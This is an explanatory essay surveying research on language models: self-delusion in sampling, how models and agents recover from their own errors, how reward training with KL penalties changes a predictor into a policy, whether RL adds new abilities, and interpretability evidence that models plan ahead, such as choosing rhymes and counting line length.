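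Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, since training on one word at a time favours "the lowest common denominator". Their own figures suggest that the problem came more from the rule for choosing tokens than from training. With nucleus sampling, the same GPT-2 model produced text with a perplexity of 13.1 and looped in only 0.4 per cent of passages, so it had learned that people often choose less likely words.

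### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of this kind of mistake. In their example, an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize always opens the right one. The argument also applies to experts who sometimes make errors.

Suppose a model learns from records of experts choosing between two doors. Each door is the good one half of the time. The experts know which it is and open it in 90 per cent of cases, but the records don't mention what they knew. If the model reads that an expert opened door 1, it can infer by Bayes' rule how likely door 1 is to be good:

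(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now the model has to choose a door itself. Across all the records, experts opened each door equally often, so the model gives both a probability of 0.5, and the software chooses at random and picks door 1. The text now shows that door 1 was opened, just as if an expert had opened it. The model makes the same inference as before and gives door 1 a probability of 0.9 of being good. But the random choice had nothing to do with the prize, so the correct probability is still 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

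The error grows with repeated choices. If the model has to choose again before it receives any evidence about what is behind the door, it picks door 1 with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it picks door 1 again, the probability it assigns to door 1 being good rises to 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99, although it has still received no evidence.

The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, a term from the theory of causal inference for an action that sets a variable from outside. Experts open door 1 more often when it is good, but the random number picks it half of the time in either case. The calculation becomes

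(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5,

and the choice no longer counts as evidence. What happens afterwards still does. If the door opens and there is no prize, the model should conclude that door 2 was the good one.

The model makes no error if it invents the whole record, including what was behind the door, because its invented experts will be right 90 per cent of the time, like the real ones. The delusion arises when something outside the model, such as a real door or a user, determines the outcome. Ortega and colleagues imagine a chatbot in a fast-food restaurant that says there are cheeseburgers and keeps returning to them however often the customer says there are only tacos. In human text, someone who says what is on the menu has usually seen it.

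They also simulated a gambler with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, and the expert being imitated chose the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. In one run, the imitator that treated its own choices as evidence played a bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. The losses didn't stop it because choosing a machine multiplied the odds that it was the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, while a loss multiplied them by 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. Each losing round therefore doubled those odds. The imitators that treated their choices as interventions tried more machines, and in all three published runs they settled on the best one.

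To train a model to do this, Ortega and colleagues let it act, ask an expert what they would have done in the same situation, and base the loss on the expert's answer. This requires an expert who is available during training, and they describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem. They expect the delusion to be negligible when the prompt already reveals what the human writer would have known. They also mention a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each movement command to the senses to help distinguish the body's own actions from outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

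A model can also treat its own mistakes as evidence of the kind of text it is writing. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models often got the last digit of a product wrong, although it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. They got it right more often when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that after writing a wrong digit, a model may continue as though wrong answers were wanted.

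Sinha and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. They then rewrote the conversation history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a clean history, but errors in the history made them less accurate too. A similar pattern appears in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that after one unusual action, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

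LeCun's assumption that errors are independent is therefore wrong, but in these cases the dependence between errors makes the models less reliable than he assumed. He also assumed that errors cannot be repaired, but some can, which makes the models more reliable than that assumption implies.

### How well do models recover?

The effect of earlier errors disappeared when Sinha and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out their thinking before they answer. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with thinking switched on were just as accurate at the hundredth turn when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward training may lead models to produce successful answers rather than likely continuations, or that the models may work out each turn afresh. In a related test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If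 the model corrected no mistakes along the way, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

Other researchers insert an error into a model's working and let it continue. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, using only questions it had first answered correctly. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning problems. In school mathematics, the model hardly ever corrected the error openly, and mostly carried on as if the wrong step were not there. A model with reasoning training carried far fewer errors through to its final answer.

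*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found both kinds of recovery. A small Qwen3 reasoning model explicitly went back and recovered in 42.7 per cent of cases on one set of mathematics problems and 81.9 per cent on another. Models from DeepSeek's R1 family gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases without correcting the error in their working.

Models without reasoning training often fail to correct errors in their own text, even when they can correct the same errors in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 such models by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The models missed 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in the user's message. Adding a word such as "Wait" after the error can prompt a correction, and training on examples that contain corrections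 makes these misses less common. The researchers planted all of the errors, so the figure doesn't show how often models miss the mistakes they make in normal use.

Repairs matter most over long runs. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 per cent of steps and has a 20 per cent chance of noticing and fixing it at each later step. After 200 steps, the probability that it is on course is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95, compared with 0.13 without repairs. In practice, some errors, such as deleting the wrong file, do permanent damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes such errors in a similar mathematical model and concludes that survival over a long run depends mainly on how quickly the agent detects and repairs errors.

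Agents now work for far longer than the compounding argument implies. The evaluation group METR measures how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives two seconds for GPT-2 and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3. By October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and newer models had no published estimate. If a 12-hour task takes 50,000 tokens, a model that could not correct its errors would need an error rate below 1 in 70,000 per token to succeed half of the time. Results on the longest tasks somewhat overstate the models' ability, since METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

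The philosopher Toby Ord initially proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate, like radioactive atoms decaying, so that each agent has a half-life. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* sets out this model, which applies LeCun's formula to whole tasks. Ord later abandoned it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the failure rate appears to fall as a task proceeds. Agents correcting their own mistakes could explain this, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks, in which the hard tasks account for most of the early failures and those still running are mostly easy.

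*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence of repairs. It examined agents that work by typing commands. In 39 to 44 per cent of their successful runs, the agent made an error, saw the result and fixed it. These runs would all count as failures under LeCun's formula.

When a command fails, the agent usually receives an error message, which can contain new information because the agent did not write it. Agents do much worse without such signals. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, but agents overlooked details and left out final steps when nothing alerted them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 runs in which an agent had made a mistake, and in 69.5 per cent of them the agent never recovered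 to solve the task.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) put agents that operate a computer back into situations where they had already gone wrong. Kimi-K3, a strong model, completed 66.9 per cent of tasks from a clean start but recovered from only 12.0 per cent of its own failed states. The tasks it had failed are probably harder than average, but the training results suggest that difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. Further training of one model on successful runs raised its success rate from 9.2 to 13.8 per cent but left its recovery rate at 0.35 per cent. Runs without mistakes contain no examples of how to recover from them. Training on examples of recovery enabled a much weaker model to recover from 14.9 per cent of Kimi-K3's failed states, more than Kimi-K3 did.

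## Does reinforcement learning turn a predictor into something else?

A base model is trained only to predict the next token. To turn it into an assistant, developers also use reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model tries something, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Researchers in this field use the word "policy" for the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and they also use it for a language model's output distribution.

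### From example answers to rewards

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on many requests, each followed by a good answer. Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, explains that a base model given the request "Write an article about American football" might continue the sentence with "and its influence on television in America" instead of writing the article. Fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the model is still learning to predict tokens that someone has written. Usually, only the assistant's words count towards the loss. Fine-tuning uses much less text than pretraining. FLAN, an early Google model of this kind, was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on about 250 million. When a stronger model writes the example answers, engineers call the method distillation.

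In the next stage, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer. For a pair of answers, its loss is −ln σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the predicted probability that people prefer that answer. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2. The reward model is a predictor in the full sense, because it estimates a human judgement and training corrects it when it is wrong. The language model, by contrast, learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

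With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer instead. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The reward is 1 if the final answer is 77, and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the software runs the code and tests its output. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers who named the method first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But there is a ground truth only for the result, not for each token in the working, so two solutions with hardly a word in common can both earn a reward of 1.

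GRPO, a common algorithm for this stage, makes the model write a group of answers to the same question. It then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

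For each token, the basic gradient in reward training is the pretraining gradient multiplied by the advantage. The multiplier is always 1 in pretraining, where the tokens come from existing documents, but it can be negative in reward training, where the model generates them. One score may cover thousands of tokens, so a mistaken step in an answer that happens to come out right becomes more likely along with everything else. Because the model trains on its own text rather than under teacher forcing, its training includes the contexts that its own mistakes create, which may be one reason why reasoning models recover from errors better than others.

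### Rewards with a penalty for change

If only the reward counted, the best strategy would be to produce nothing but the highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let q(x) be the old probability of a whole answer x, p(x) its new probability and r(x) its reward. Training then tries to maximise the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of

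r(x) − β ln(p(x) / q(x)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

To find the best possible p, define

p*(x) = q(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of q(x) e^(r(x)/β) over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln(p*(x) / q(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels q(x) and leaves the average of

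β ln Z − β ln(p(x) / p*(x)).

The first term is the same whatever the model does. The second averages to −β times the divergence between p and p*, so the objective is highest when p equals p*. At that maximum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). This is a standard result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, and the penalty strength β is 0.5. A keeps its weight of 0.7, while B's weight becomes 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22. Dividing both by their total gives new probabilities of about 0.24 for A and 0.76 for B. B's new probability would be only 0.41 at β = 2, but 0.9999 at β = 0.1. The old probabilities still matter, so at β = 0.5, a third answer with a reward of 1 and an old probability of one in a billion would stay below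 eight in a billion.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The old distribution is the prior, and the reward acts as evidence that an answer is good. In the example, the odds of B against A start at 3 to 7. The evidence multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.4, which gives about 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.76. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the best model reproduces the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. On this reading, an assistant is still a kind of predictor, one that estimates how people would continue a text if the result were good.

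The reading becomes less convincing as the penalty shrinks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty gives a modest update, whereas a weak one amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth. A weak penalty may do little harm when a program checks the answers, because the trained model is then close to the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative proportions unchanged. It is riskier with a reward model, whose scores only approximate what people want. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which human annotators agreed only 68 and 72 per cent of the time. At β = 0.01, a difference of 0.1 between two scores multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000, even if the difference is an error.

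Without any penalty, the formula no longer applies. If several answers share the highest reward, the model can divide its probability among them in any way, including always giving the same one. The base model then affects the outcome only as the starting point for training, though this effect may still be large because developers can stop before the new model has moved far. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early.

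Korbak and colleagues went further and argued that the penalty, rather than the reward, explains why the method works. They cited models that lost fluency and variety when trained on reward alone, and methods that successfully match a target distribution without reinforcement learning. Later practice counts against this as a general explanation. Lambert reports that developers usually drop the penalty when training models to solve mathematics problems, as they did for Open-Reasoner-Zero and Mistral's Magistral, although the penalty is returning in the training of agents for long tasks.

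### What happens to the probabilities

A base model's probabilities can be well calibrated, and reward training can make them less so. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 points after post-training. This result comes from one old model, but there is a general reason to expect the effect.

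Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and these match their true chances of being correct. If a correct answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With the penalty weight β set to 0.5, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.84. Without a penalty, that rises to 1, although A is still correct only 70 per cent of the time. Always choosing the likelier answer gives the highest average reward, for the same reason that it beats sampling when the aim is to guess a covered word.

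Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, with 16 answers per problem. After training, its accuracy rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, and its answers became twice as long. The average number of different openings among the 16 answers fell from 15.6 to 3.2, and the trained model typically began with "Alright, I have this problem". Most of the lost variety was in the wording, since the number of different final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0.

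Reward training can also make a model worse at its original task of predicting text. If people write A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. After the update in the first example, to 0.24 and 0.76, the loss on the same text would be 1.08. How much the loss rises on novels or news reports depends on how far the changes spread beyond the kinds of prompt used in reward training. Dalvi describes a safeguard that OpenAI used in 2022. Alongside the reward and a penalty for change, the training objective included a term for ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text, so the model kept learning to predict during reward training.

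### New abilities or better choices?

Reward training might teach a model to do new things, or it might only make the model more likely to do what it already could. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

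*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward training on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The original model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that its trained version could, and it gave the trained version's solutions a high probability.

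Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 hardest school problems that one base model had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap. Adding a small penalty for departing from the base model left accuracy on one attempt about the same but greatly reduced success over 128 attempts. Distillation produced a model that beat its base model at every number of attempts.

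If reward training only concentrates a model's probabilities, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of every whole text to the fourth power. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens each next-token distribution separately. In the earlier example, a low temperature favours "mat", the most probable word, while sharpening whole texts favours "floor", which led to the most probable two-token text. No computer can list all possible texts, so Karan and Du's program repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the two versions' probabilities. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

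These are their results for two models, as percentages of problems solved with one attempt. The reward training used only mathematics problems.

| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened whole texts | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
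| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model, sampling at a low temperature alone closed two thirds of the gap in mathematics, so comparisons with plain sampling overstate the effect of reward training.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same sharpening method to the harder AIME problems and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. Even on the easier mathematics set, it recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the improvement from reward training in three pairs of models. They then ran the base model and the trained model together, taking the token from the trained model wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but the combination recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from reward training.

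Simple imitations of the trained model did worse. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the way the trained model checks its work, cut accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. So the trained model had learned where a check or a change of direction would help. Each such choice changes the text that the base model continues from, so a few tokens can change a whole answer.

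Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the base model's internal activity. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector, a list of numbers that produces that behaviour when added to the base model's internal activity. They used the trained model to choose when to apply each vector. For models trained with rewards, this closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and trained models, but for distilled models it closed only 11 per cent. The vectors may contain some of what the trained model had learned, because the researchers fitted them to its tokens, but so few vectors could hardly store solutions to particular problems.

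Other experiments found abilities that the starting model didn't show. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what a program should do, first on examples and then with rewards. The reward-trained version stayed ahead at every number of attempts. Within 256 attempts, it solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, while the reverse happened only once. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which gained 2.1 percentage points on single attempts but solved fewer problems within 64. The results with many attempts differ in direction:

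| | Attempts | Solved before reward training (%) | Solved after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 256 | 68.3 | 66.8 |
| *What Broke & Why*, Qwen3-14B | 64 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| *AuXSpec*, 27B model | 256 | 85.7 | 96.3 |

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of reward training depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, rewards can make them more frequent. If it can perform every step but never combines them, rewards may teach the combination. Qu cites an experiment in which a model learned two functions, f and g, separately, and then learned from rewards to compute f(g(x)), which its earlier training had left out. But in Qu's own tests on three small models, some that had mastered every step didn't improve, because they never produced a complete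 solution during training. Adding a modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for reward training to succeed.

The failure follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward is zero and so equals the group's average. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability, and then trained with rewards. After three rounds, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability may have come from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone can supply it.

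*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that rewards can also produce a new ability by making existing steps more reliable. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.6^20, or about 0.004 per cent. If rewards on shorter tasks raise its accuracy to 95 per cent per step, the chance is about 36 per cent. Before this training, the model could already do each step, but its chance of completing the task even once in 256 attempts was less than 1 per cent. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) shows mathematically that rewards for the final answer can efficiently teach a model to combine steps if getting an intermediate step right clearly improves the chance of success. Otherwise the model may settle on a worse method.

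The dispute is partly about what it means for a base model to have an ability. Softmax gives every token some probability, so in theory a base model can produce any text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. A more useful test is whether it would do so in a feasible number of attempts. By this test, reward training mostly selected existing abilities in the general mathematics experiments and added some in the experiments on specifications and combined functions. Since the same weights serve all problems, success on easier problems can also bring harder ones within reach, so the base model's initial range isn't necessarily a permanent limit. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. Lambert still lists the matter as an open question.

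### When is "policy" the better word?

After reward training, a model still gives a probability for every possible next token, but what makes those probabilities right or wrong changes. If a base model gives "floor" a probability of 0.3 and people write "floor" half the time, the model is wrong. The probabilities of a model trained only on rewards are wrong if different ones would earn more reward, regardless of how often people write a word. Dalvi compares such a model to a chess program that learns by playing. The program gives each possible move a probability, and nobody takes these numbers as a forecast of what a human player would do.

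"Prediction" therefore fits a base model and a model fine-tuned on example answers. When training with rewards also includes a substantial penalty for moving away from the base model, both "prediction" and "policy" fit, because the best policy is also the base model's prediction updated on the evidence that the answer is good. "Policy" is the better word when the penalty is weak or absent and the reward depends on the result, as it often does in training for mathematics and programming. Even then, the trained model and the base model in Zhang and colleagues' combined system preferred the same token at about 96 per cent of positions.

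## Does a model trained on the next token plan further ahead?

A language model outputs one next-token distribution at a time, but it computes a great deal to produce each one. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token in the text. Through a mechanism called attention, the computation at one token can use the numbers from earlier tokens, so what the model works out at the fifth word is still available at the tenth. The model could therefore have settled on a later word long before writing it.

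The right next token sometimes depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an", and "an" is right only if a word like "accountant" follows. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested five Qwen3 models on sentences like this. The largest, with 14 billion weights, usually wrote "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Before the largest model chose the article, its internal activity represented "accountant". Suppressing that activity made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly given "a" a higher probability than "an", making that activity five times as strong greatly raised the probability of "an".

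### How later tokens shape earlier computation

Pretraining can also reward computation that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones. In "The cat sat on the floor", the loss on "floor" depends partly on the numbers the network computed at "cat", because attention carries them forward. Backpropagation traces that loss back to the computation at "cat", and training adjusts the weights to make that computation more useful for predicting "floor".

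Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ be a separate copy of the weights, used only at position i. The full gradient is the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all positions i and all j ≥ i. The terms with j = i train each position to improve its own prediction, and the terms with j > i train it to help later predictions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which earlier computation could help later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, leaving out the gradient terms that adjust earlier computation to improve later predictions. These models can still use the results of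 their earlier computation.

They first tried an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each step, a small network received a random number x and usually had to return it, but occasionally had to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. That sum is hard to compute all at once, but easy if the network has worked out each sine as the number arrived. Ordinary training produced this strategy even when the network needed the sum only 1 per cent of the time. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26; the ordinary network's loss was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10.

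On real text, the difference was much smaller. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain most of GPT-2's performance. In the Pythia family, the gap widened with model size, from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion, the largest Wu and colleagues tested. All the training passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiments don't show how much a model prepares over several pages.

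### Beliefs about a hidden process

A model may not need any special preparation for later tokens if predicting the next one well already requires an estimate of what is producing the text. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Mess3, a simple process that has three hidden states, A, B and C, and emits one letter at each step. Suppose the process stays in the same state with a probability of 0.9 and moves to each of the others with a probability of 0.05. It then emits the letter of its current state with a probability of 0.85 and each other letter with a probability of 0.075.

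An observer who sees only the letters can use Bayes' rule to estimate the state. At the start, each state has a probability of one third. After the letter A, the probabilities are 0.85 for state A and 0.075 for each of the others. If the next letter is B, they change to about 0.36 for state A, 0.59 for state B and 0.05 for the third state. A second A would instead raise the probability of state A to 0.97.

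These three probabilities add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Plotting the point for every possible sequence of letters produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. The network was trained only to predict the next letter, without being given the hidden states or the triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded its internal numbers at every position and found a linear projection, a fixed set of weighted sums, that turned them into points in the triangle. These points closely reproduced the fractal.

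An observer's belief about the state determines the probability of every possible continuation. With Mess3, though, the next-letter probabilities alone determine the belief, so the fractal doesn't prove that the network represents anything beyond them. Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and repeats. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether it is the first random bit or the second, but the probabilities of longer continuations differ. The network's internal numbers distinguished such cases, although the information was spread over several layers.

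### Counting characters to predict a line break

In many documents, the lines break at a fixed width, such as 60 characters. To predict a line break, a model needs the line width, the number of characters in the current line and the length of the next word. After 55 characters, "tax" would fit on the line, but "accountant" wouldn't. The model receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it must also have learned how long each token is.

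Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, tracks the room left on a line of text. They found that the model represents the character count as a position on a curve in the space of its internal numbers. Different internal features are active over different stretches of the curve, and Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. As the model reads, it adds up token lengths, which moves its position along the curve. Attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens, then "twist" the curve so that comparing it with the line width shows how much room is left.

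Nobody could have inferred the curve and its rotation from the model's prediction task alone. The Astral Codex Ten essay uses this study in its comparison of language models with brains. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a small network trained on line breaks started to predict them accurately when such a curve formed. Erasing the character count from the network's internal activity had no effect early in training but had a growing effect as the curve developed. Larger models are not always better at predicting line breaks, according to *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*.

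### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found stronger evidence of planning in the same Claude model. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan, expecting it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

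To see what the model was doing, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of its computation using 30 million features. Ideally, each feature is active for one recognisable thing, such as rabbits or the end of a line. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" feature also made the word "like" more probable, through features for comparisons.

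The researchers then changed the original model's activity at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both rhymes and added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same change had no effect at any other token.

They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" inserted, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

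The 70 per cent figure measures how well the model can write towards a word someone else chose. How often it chooses one itself is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes.

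### How common is planning?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 models whose weights are public, with between 1 and 32 billion weights each. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the last word of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering worked about as often as the model rhymed without it, and Maar and colleagues concluded that planning is universal.

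But altering the activity at "wing" is almost the same as replacing the word. A model that waited until the end of the second line and then looked back for a rhyme would respond in the same way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared the last word with the line break after it. They took pairs of lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the model's activity at one token from one line to the other. These are the percentages of second lines that then took the other line's rhyme, in tests on five pairs:

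| | Activity copied at the last word | Activity copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In the largest model of each family, a simple decoder could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at that point, as Claude did, while the others continued to rely on the last word itself. Finding information inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen similarly note that a decoder could easily predict the future outputs of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though such a model has no need to plan.

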